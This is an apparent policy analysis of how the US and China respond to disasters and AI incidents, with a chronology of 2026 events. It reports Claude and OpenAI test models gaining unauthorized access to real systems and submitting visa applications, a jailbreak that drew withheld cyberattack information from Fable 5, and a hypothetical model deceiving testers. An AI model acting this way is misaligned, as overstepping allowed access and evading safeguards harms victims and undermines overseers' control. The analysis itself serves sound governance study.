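On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the national commission blamed BP and its contractors. Halliburton, for example, had supplied the well with cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The commission also blamed the government, which had no meaningful rules on how to cement a well or test the cement.

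The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department since 1982. It promoted offshore energy, policed its safety and collected the government's revenue from it, so strict enforcement could hurt its other work. On May 19, 2010, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed an order to separate these jobs (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). The revenue office moved elsewhere in the department on October 1. A year later, the rest split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, according to BOEM.

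Salazar had less success in court. On May 28 he suspended new deepwater drilling in the Gulf for six months, and companies that served the rigs sued. On June 22, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman barred the government from enforcing the moratorium. According to ELR's summary, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), the judge saw no evidence that Salazar had considered alternatives or weighed safety against the policy of developing offshore leases. An appeals court refused on July 8 to restore the moratorium.

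Four days later, Salazar issued a new suspension based on drilling equipment rather than water depth. He lifted it on October 12. The companies had won in both courts, but most new deepwater drilling stayed suspended for more than four months. A president who ordered a broad halt to AI releases could also lose in court and still get much of the delay he wanted. Export controls would be harder to challenge than Salazar's moratorium.

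Congress did little. Members considered raising the $75 million cap on a company's liability for spill damages to as much as $10 billion, or removing it, but smaller drillers feared they couldn't afford the insurance. None of the proposals had become law by the end of 2010.

In January 2011 the national commission called for a safety agency within Interior that would be completely separate from leasing, according to ENR's *Oil spill panel calls for new federal safety body*. It also wanted the industry to create its own version of INPO, outside the American Petroleum Institute (API). API was the industry's main lobbyist and also wrote many technical standards that the government had adopted as rules. It had spent years resisting a requirement that companies have complete safety management systems, which became mandatory only after the spill. One industry representative told the commission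 that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

API objected that one incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, and it was already developing a deepwater safety program, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. In March 2011 it founded the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization, an arrangement the commission had advised against. The center supports audits of companies' safety systems. The commission had also expected an oil version of INPO to be harder to build, because offshore companies are more varied than nuclear utilities and worry that inspectors from other companies will learn their trade secrets.

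The government's reform lasted less than 15 years, until Interior merged the two bureaus again in July 2026. Democrats and environmentalists said the merger reversed key reforms made after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading lawmakers had requested an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Salazar had split the bureaus by order, which was easier to undo than an act of Congress.

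### The pattern and its exceptions

| | Three Mile Island | September 11 | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or attack | Accident | Attack | Accident |
| Who was blamed | Operators, utility, suppliers, regulator | Al-Qaeda, airport screeners, FAA, intelligence agencies | BP, its contractors, regulator |
| Existing regulator | NRC | FAA, for airport security | Minerals Management Service |
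| Time to reform | INPO in 9 months; new powers for the NRC's chair in 18 | TSA law in 10 weeks; Homeland Security law in 14 months; intelligence law in 39 | Order to split the regulator in 1 month; split complete in 17; industry center in 11 |
| Who gained power | NRC's chair, FEMA, INPO | TSA, Department of Homeland Security, director of national intelligence | Separate leasing and safety bureaus; an industry center inside API |
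| Did private ownership survive? | Yes | Yes for airlines; most private screening ended | Yes |

The three cases fit the broad pattern but are weak evidence for it. If a coin toss had decided whether each disaster strengthened security agencies or reformed the regulator, the predicted combination would still have come up one time in eight. The only attack among the three also killed far more people than the two accidents combined, so the death toll could explain the government's response as well as the hijackers' intent does.

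The 1984 chemical leak in Bhopal, India, gives some reason to think that a disaster's scale doesn't alone determine the response. The leak killed thousands of people, and one lasting result was Responsible Care, a voluntary safety program that the chemical industry launched in Canada in 1985 and that had spread to 53 countries by 2011. The national commission on Deepwater Horizon thought the program worked mostly through peer pressure among executives. But the deaths were in India, so Bhopal can't show what American leaders would have done if thousands of Americans had died.

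The details also don't fit the pattern neatly. After Three Mile Island, an emergency agency under the president took over some of the regulator's power, and Carter could have gone much further by asking Congress for the single administrator that the Kemeny Commission recommended. After 9/11, much of the reform moved authority within the government. For example, the FAA, a civilian regulator, lost its security role to the TSA, another civilian agency.

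The government's takeover of airport screening is the most useful precedent from 9/11 for AI. Private screening companies lost their business because they had failed to stop the attack. After the hypothetical grid attack, an AI developer would resemble both the airline that owned the plane and the company that screened the passengers. Officials who followed the 9/11 example would leave the developer in private hands and take over the screening. Federal staff might then verify customers' identities, watch for misuse and decide who could use the strongest models.

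Taking over the monitoring of AI usage would be harder for a government than taking over airport screening was. The TSA could train tens of thousands of people to inspect bags within a year, but few people can recognize an attack in a model's usage records, and most of them work for AI companies. Airlines also had little reason to fight to keep screening, which was unpopular and costly. An AI company would resist a takeover more strongly, because its usage records contain its customers' secrets and reveal a good deal about its own products.

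### Disasters that left no new institution

All three cases are famous because large reforms followed them. A forecaster can use them to suggest what a reform might look like, but not to estimate how often disasters lead to one. That estimate would require a list of all disasters of similar size, including those that most people have forgotten.

One of them was the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 workers, four more than died on the Deepwater Horizon, and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which already existed, found that BP had cut costs and neglected the risk of a catastrophe. BP appointed a panel under former secretary of state James Baker and then an independent expert to monitor its progress. The explosion did not lead to a new federal agency or a refining industry body like INPO.

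The number of deaths doesn't explain why the oil spill led to larger institutional changes than Texas City did. The spill stayed in the news for months and exposed a regulator that had an obvious conflict of interest and that a cabinet secretary could break up by order. Texas City was over in a day, and most of the blame fell on one company. An AI accident that a developer could contain quickly might likewise lead to little more than an outside monitor at that company.

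The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 is a better comparison for the grid attack. Criminals broke into the company's computers, and for several days the company shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. Within three weeks, the TSA ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. It could do so because the 2001 aviation security law had also given it authority over pipelines. The government did not take over the company or create a new pipeline security agency.

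The attack therefore fits the prediction that security agencies gain power, but not the prediction that the government takes over work done by private companies, because officials already had an agency that could give the order they wanted. Similarly, if the White House and the Commerce Department can already hold back an AI model, they may use that power after an attack and see no need for a regulator.

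### How frontier AI differs

After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, officials could reorganize an existing regulator. The NRC and the Minerals Management Service were flawed, but they had inspectors, technical staff and the power to refuse permission. No US agency has a comparable legal power over frontier AI, which is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI accident would follow the same pattern. Officials in a hurry would have to turn to whoever already had capable staff, which could easily mean the NSA. Congress could build an agency from nothing, as it did with the TSA, but that was after the 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

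The lack of a regulator would also weaken any industry body. The national commission on Deepwater Horizon warned that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. Its examples include the electric utilities, which relied on a voluntary plan for coal ash after federal regulators had stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. No agency backs the six AI companies' September accord with the White House the way the NRC backs INPO.

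Six AI chief executives could meet more easily than 26, and they could shame a careless colleague in the same way. But most nuclear utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that had little to lose by sharing their problems. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so their worries about trade secrets are closer to the oil industry's. Developers of open-weight models and foreign companies might not join a similar body for AI, much as the reactor startups have stayed out of INPO.

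Whether the leading AI companies police one another after an accident depends largely on how the public reacts. The utilities founded INPO because they believed that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. AI companies will have the same reason to cooperate if customers respond to an accident by distrusting every model. They will have less reason if customers switch to a competitor, because the other companies will then profit from the accident.

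AI also differs from civilian reactors and oil rigs, which the Pentagon had no wish to run, because of its military value and the rivalry with China. The country's dependence on imported oil under Carter comes closest to the pressure a president would feel today. It made Carter unwilling to halt nuclear power, and competition with China could make a president equally unwilling to halt AI. But that competition would also give security agencies a reason to get involved in AI laboratories, even after an accident that involved no enemy, whereas oil imports gave the military no reason to get involved in nuclear plants.

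The loss of the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* in 1963 killed 129 people. Within 54 days, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. Under this program, the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority checks that they comply. As of 2011, the Navy had not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. It had also kept full control of its submarines and reformed itself without a civilian regulator.

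After each of these accidents, whoever had been running the technology kept running it. The utilities kept their reactors, the oil companies kept their wells, and the Navy kept its submarines. If AI follows the same course, an accident in 2027 would leave the AI companies running it under closer supervision. An accident a few years later, after the military had taken custody of the strongest models, would probably leave the military in control of those models.

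## How the US government responded to AI incidents in 2026

AI companies kept running their own models throughout 2026, much as utilities kept their reactors after Three Mile Island. But officials gained considerable influence over who could use the newest models and when. They were reacting to a contract dispute, an alarming new capability, a suspected jailbreak and test models that broke into other organizations' computers. Apparently nobody died in any of these episodes, so they are small tests of who acts first and how much of that influence officials keep once the immediate worry has passed.

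### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first confrontation was over the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, without the company's exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also stopped defense contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic's challenge to the designation was before two federal courts in April, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, and the administration was still fighting it in August.

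The threat to compel Anthropic to supply a model contradicts the ban, because compulsion makes sense only if the military needs the model, and the ban implies that it can manage without it. In the end the Pentagon didn't need to compel anyone. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. As long as several companies have models of similar quality, the government loses little when one refuses.

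Trump then turned the dispute into general policy. On June 5 he signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that companies also need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. After a misalignment accident, a developer that wanted to switch off a faulty model everywhere would therefore need permission to switch off the military's copies.

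### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April, Anthropic warned about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. No official had ordered this. The NSA reportedly used Mythos in the same period, so the Pentagon was apparently using the strongest model from a company it had just blacklisted. The six-month transition in Hegseth's order may have allowed this, but the NSA's use suggests that the agency wanted the model regardless of the department's view of Anthropic.

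The announcement also led to the June executive order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked on the approach for about ten weeks with two White House offices, the Treasury and Commerce departments, and national security agencies. So Anthropic was helping one part of the government design a review system while suing another.

Trump pulled an earlier draft of the order on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. That draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The order he signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days, and the period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Developers may also work with the government to choose those partners (Davis Wright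 Tremaine, 2026).

An executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Accounts differ on who leads this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the Treasury leads, with the Pentagon and Homeland Security, while De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) calls the group NSA-led. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, already had access to new models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the order gives it only a supporting role.

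The Congressional Research Service also sees a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. This affects who looks qualified to lead, because the NSA is a much more obvious choice for dealing with hacking than for dealing with a model that disobeys its developer.

On June 5, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate AI. A week later, the Commerce Department forced a leading company to take its two most advanced models offline.

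### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers.

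On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get the model to reveal information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

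Senior officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to avoid the order. Sacks said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Other White House officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90-minute deadline came after hours of argument.

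The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its older ones online. Nolan reports that the government had never used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The Harvard Law Review considers the export rules a strained fit for such an order, but Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated.

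Over the weekend, senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington. During the next two weeks, the company worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

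Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back before Fable 5. It had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it. Officials seem to have cared about the users at least as much as about the model's abilities, which makes their response more like the takeover of airport screening after 9/11 than like product regulation.

### The disputed evidence

On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. By June 30, the company had reviewed Amazon's report and said the technique had led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

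Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, so if these results are right, attackers lost almost no capability because of the order.

They also weaken another possible reason for the order, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, since such a group could apparently have gotten the same help from Kimi. Semafor reported that officials suspected this had happened, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

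Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and designed the comparison itself. But the government made its case hard to assess by keeping the letter and the reasons for it from the public. CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The order may still have been reasonable on June 12, because the model was three days old and officials couldn't yet know whether Amazon's technique would unlock more than it had in the tests. They acted about a day after Jassy's warning, and a proper review of the evidence took two weeks.

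Critics also questioned the government's motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the earlier feud made it hard to tell whether the government wanted to make people safer or to crush a company it disliked. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

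Most of what remained afterward took the form of promises. Anthropic committed to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. It also began drafting an industry standard for the severity of jailbreaks with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had led to the order. Under the draft, developers would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

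- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others can find it.

If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A standard like this could have given both sides something other than trust to debate on June 12. Unless officials write their own version, it would also let companies define when a fault is serious enough for the government to act.

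### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 but showed the model to officials first. At their request, OpenAI began with a limited launch on June 26. *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, from PYMNTS, reports that two White House offices, one for science and technology and the other for cybersecurity, took part in the discussions. It also reports that the White House approved the partners in the launch, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

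OpenAI also said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad release.

Hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and also had to hold back its best model. OpenAI did get a request rather than an order, but that could be because the administration favored it or because it agreed. Officials say they also began with a request to Anthropic and turned to export controls only after Amodei refused. Since the company that had feuded with the administration was also the one that refused, these two cases aren't enough to separate the explanations.

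### Licensing in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, an argument he had made at length in August for the Center for American Progress. Officials now set the standards that a new frontier model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public gets it. Trump wrote in the June order that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing, but after what happened to Anthropic, other companies have good reason to treat requests as mandatory. An administration official told Axios in June that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

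People with different politics reached the same conclusion. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, says that when Trump signed the order, its author predicted an involuntary approval system. Axios' *AI+ Government* instead calls officials' case-by-case, company-by-company interventions "shadow AI policy".

Licensing describes what happened to GPT-5.6 well. The order against Fable 5 was closer to a product recall, because it came after the launch and after tests the government took part in. Those tests gave Anthropic no protection, whereas a license would have given it some. An ordinary licensing agency also publishes its criteria and lets applicants appeal. Under the June order, officials have no deadline for answering developers, who have little means of challenging a finding that their model is covered, according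 to Wilson Sonsini. In these respects, companies might be better off with a formal license.

According to Conner, the public doesn't know which models the secret August framework covers, who has seen it, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework on September 2 (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information. Conner warns of two hypothetical abuses, in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a model, or delays a company's release to help a competitor in which he has invested. Outsiders would struggle to detect either one.

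Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Conner wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The disagreement is mostly about who should decide whether a model is released and who should be able to overrule those decisions.

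### Escaped models and the Super Intelligence Force

In July, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported, on July 30, three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These incidents had identifiable victims, while nobody has publicly shown that the Fable jailbreak had any. Officials nevertheless responded more mildly to them than to the jailbreak, mostly by requesting information. Anthropic planned its own analysis and an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

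Part of the reason may be practical. Export controls can cut off a model's users, which suited a suspected jailbreak. But these failures happened during the companies' own tests, where the remedy is better containment, and officials had no similar tool for careless testing.

Stan reports that Trump has called the September 29 accord, which promises monitoring and audits, "morally binding", a phrase that implies no court would enforce it. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads with Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has also taken on an unusual job for the head of the intelligence agencies. He now leads domestic discussions of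 technology and economic policy on AI, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120 days end about February 12, 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds the reporting system.

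The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incident was very mild, but there was no attacker to catch, so under the earlier hypothesis a civilian regulator should have gained more power. Instead, a defense official got the job of collecting the reports. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but have announced no penalties.

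### The episodes of 2026

| Episode | Trigger | Who raised the alarm | Who decided | Instrument | How long it lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute, from February | Anthropic's limits on military use | The Pentagon | Trump and Hegseth | Threat of compulsion, ban on federal use, supply-chain designation | Still in court in August | OpenAI's classified contract; stricter terms for AI suppliers |
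| Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic | Anthropic | Release to selected partners only | About two months, until Fable 5 | Restricted access to the strongest version |
| Executive order, June 2 | Mythos | Anthropic | Trump | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days | Still in force | A secret framework, finalized in August |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | A suspected jailbreak | Amazon | The White House and Commerce | Export controls | 18 days | Anthropic's promises of early access and fast reporting |
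| GPT-5.6, June 26 | A powerful new model | OpenAI, by showing it to officials | The White House | A request | 12 days | A precedent for waiting for approval |
| Escaped test models, July | Break-ins at other organizations | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly the companies | Disclosure, requests for records, a state subpoena | No known federal restriction on a model | Reviews by the companies and more demand for reporting |
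| Accord and task force, from September 29 | No single incident | Companies, through earlier disclosures | Trump | Voluntary promises and a White House task force | Report due after 120 days | An incident reporting system, still under construction |

### Who gained power

The executive branch acted alone in every federal intervention. Senators wrote to the administration about the framework, and members of Congress introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, but none of Trump's actions required a vote in Congress. The courts had little influence on release decisions because both restrictions ended within three weeks.

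The outcome is best described as presidential control, with security agencies handling much of the work. Security officials gained the formal lead through the NSA's role under the June order and Clayton's and Michael's positions on the task force. But the task force answers to the president and his chief of staff, and the Treasury secretary and a White House adviser were prominent in the June confrontation. Clayton is also a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Trump may have appointed him as much out of trust as for the office he holds.

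Release authority shifted toward the government more than any of the other five powers that make up control. The government also strengthened its access to models for its own use through the OpenAI contract, the June 5 memorandum and Anthropic's promises. Companies kept ownership, custody of the weights and authority over training. Officials got what they wanted in June without taking any of these three powers, which supports the soft-nationalization account.

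The procedures that the restrictions produced outlasted them. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after promising to show its next models to the government early, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after agreeing to wait for permission. Both companies gave up some freedom over later products. Commerce may have to keep relying on private orders to individual companies unless the government accepts broader safety rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

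Companies raised most of the alarms, so the government's power depends on their willingness to share what they know. The events of June could make them more reluctant. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that the order might discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic responded by promising more openness, but it had little choice while its best models were offline. The reporting system has a similar weakness because Michael, as Kahn reports, has publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives. A company that discovers an embarrassing fault will have to decide whether to report it to an official who may already be hostile to it. Firm penalties for failing to report would help, as would sending the reports to someone with no stake in Pentagon contracts.

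### Why a deadly incident could turn out differently

The seven rows of the table describe what was in effect one long episode, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent cases would. Mythos led to the executive order and made officials nervous about Fable 5, and the order against Fable 5 made OpenAI more likely to accept a delay. The same president and many of the same advisers and companies were involved throughout.

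The administration was also hard to predict from its record. Within ten days it went from disclaiming any licensing system to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. CSIS had good reasons to call the June order light-touch, but that description was out of date within a week. A forecaster who now expects the approach of late 2026 to continue could overestimate government intervention, just as CSIS underestimated it.

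Mass casualties would change the incentives behind most of these decisions. The restriction in June, a mild case, lasted 18 days. A better classifier was enough to resolve it, and restoring the model carried little political risk. After hundreds of deaths, no official would want to approve bringing the model back online, even if engineers had fixed the fault, so a similar restriction could easily become permanent.

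Congress would also behave differently after a deadly AI attack. It could leave AI to the president in 2026 because few voters had suffered from its inaction. After 9/11, by contrast, Congress created the TSA in ten weeks. The executive would probably still act first, but a statute could set the lasting arrangement and might strengthen a regulator, the military or the president himself.

Private ownership is just as untested. It lasted through 2026 because officials could get what they wanted with letters, requests and contracts. No incident that year required them to run a model against its developer's wishes or take over a laboratory whose managers they no longer trusted. The president also did not have to respond to a foreign government that had killed Americans with an American model, which would give the Pentagon a much larger role than it had in June.

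The government's record in 2026 is a better guide to the first two days after an incident than to the following year. Officials mostly start with whatever tools and contacts they have, and in 2026 they gained a precedent for a Commerce Department letter, direct lines to chief executives, and companies' promises to report faults. If the hypothetical grid attack happened in January 2027, many of the same people would be on the calls, and a demand to withdraw the model within hours would not be surprising. An attack in 2030 would come under a different president. Because almost everything the government gained in 2026 rests on executive orders, private letters and voluntary promises, that president could keep all of it or cancel most of it without asking Congress.

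## Control after an incident in China and the United States

Chinese officials already have a say over the release of AI models, a power that American officials had to improvise in June 2026. A company must register a generative AI model that could sway public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before offering it to the Chinese public. An incident in China would therefore change less about who controls releases than one in the United States, but it could change more about who guards the weights, decides what to train and runs the company.

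### Who takes charge in China

In February 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national plan for all types of emergency, the *国家突发事件总体应急预案*. The plan is based on the emergency response law, the *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee revised in 2024. The law gives the Party the leading role and recognizes four types of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order.

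AI isn't one of the four. AI safety appears once in the plan, in a list of things to monitor that also includes the weather, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that China classifies AI incidents alongside natural disasters, which is a lot to read into one entry. In a real AI emergency, officials would have to fit the event into an existing category, and the category would determine who coordinates the response:

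| What officials call the event | Who coordinates |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, data or information security incident | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator |
| Major threat to public order, such as terrorism | Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police |
| Disease outbreak | National Health Commission |
| Industrial accident | Ministry of Emergency Management |

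The CAC is also a Party office, and it serves a commission that President Xi Jinping chairs. The industry ministry has a supporting role, helping to keep emergency communications running and maintaining a national database of software vulnerabilities.

In China, the Party committee and government of the affected province normally direct the response, even in the most serious emergencies. The central leadership can then set up a national command body with members from the Party, the cabinet and the military.

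The plan gives no role to the Central National Security Commission, which Xi also chairs, or to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Both would surely get involved if an attack looked foreign, but how they would divide the work with the CAC is not public.

Under the plan, authorities can requisition companies' property as emergency supplies but must return it or pay compensation afterward. This power might cover servers, but applying it to a company or its model weights would be hard to justify. Whoever activates an emergency response must also declare it over, and command posts at the scene must then disband. This requirement somewhat resembles the expiry dates that would help in the United States, but nobody outside the Party can enforce it.

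### Reporting within hours

China sets much shorter deadlines for reporting cyber incidents than the United States does. According to Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025), an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a serious incident to the police and its supervising department. In the gravest cases, that department has another 30 minutes to tell national regulators, so they should learn of an attack on the grid within 90 minutes of its discovery. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, which has one more hour to pass on reports of the gravest incidents.

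A company's first report can be brief. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, as translated by China Law Library, companies have 24 hours to add the likely cause and 30 days after the incident ends to explain it fully, including who was liable. Companies and individual managers face heavier penalties if a late or false report leads to serious harm, but may get leniency if they took proper precautions and reported on time.

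Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025) sets out four severity levels, and the duty to report starts at the second-lowest. Under a 2023 draft of the grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, an incident can reach the top level if it cuts off power or water for more than 10 million people or causes direct losses above 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

These rules fit AI badly because they define an incident as harm to a network operator's own networks, systems or data. If hackers use a Chinese model to attack a power company, the power company clearly has to report the attack, but it is much less clear whether the model's developer does, since its own network was not harmed. A laboratory that catches its model deceiving testers may not have to report the deception.

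American state laws have longer deadlines but apply directly to AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law with a 72-hour deadline takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortly before the hypothetical grid attack.

### What China has prepared for

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, found that China's rules require safety assessments and incident reports, but that its measures to prevent an AI catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. The national standard for generative AI covers 31 risks, mostly related to content, discrimination, fair business practices, individual rights and reliability. A February 2024 draft had also included instructions for developers to watch for models that could copy themselves,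 write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons.

In September 2025, a national standards committee issued nonbinding guidelines for AI emergencies, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

The paper's main proposal is to make registration depend on a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's written commitment to add specific safeguards once a model develops specific dangerous abilities. Developers would also have to test for those abilities. Frontier safety policies are rare in China. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, but none has, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

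If an incident persuaded Beijing to adopt this proposal, the CAC would probably gain the most power, because it runs the registration system. It could add a test for hacking ability to its existing requirements, whereas Congress would have to create a comparable licensing power. But the researchers admit that companies might underreport problems in a system that relies partly on self-auditing.

China's one small precedent involved OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that many Chinese companies and local governments adopted in early 2026. China's internet emergency center warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that attackers could take it over. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. In June, American officials instead restricted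 what a developer could offer, which would have been harder with OpenClaw because its code was already public.

### Beijing's levers over private laboratories

Several tools let Chinese officials influence an AI company without owning it:

- **Registration:** Under rules from 2023, the CAC can keep a model off the public market or order a company to suspend a service in serious cases.
- **Security reviews:** The CAC can investigate how a company handles data. Draft police rules, *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, would also let the police inspect companies' premises and, after giving notice, test many of their systems by trying to break in.
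- **Procurement:** Government agencies are large customers, and official advice leaves them free to choose among suppliers. CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) recommend no particular model.
- **Computing power:** State-owned companies are building large computing centers, and the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* call for a bigger supply of computing power, data and talent. Officials can steer that supply toward companies that cooperate.
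- **Party organizations:** Party rules require a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and company law obliges the owners to accommodate it. A branch in a private company can't formally overrule the board, but it gives officials a channel to people inside.

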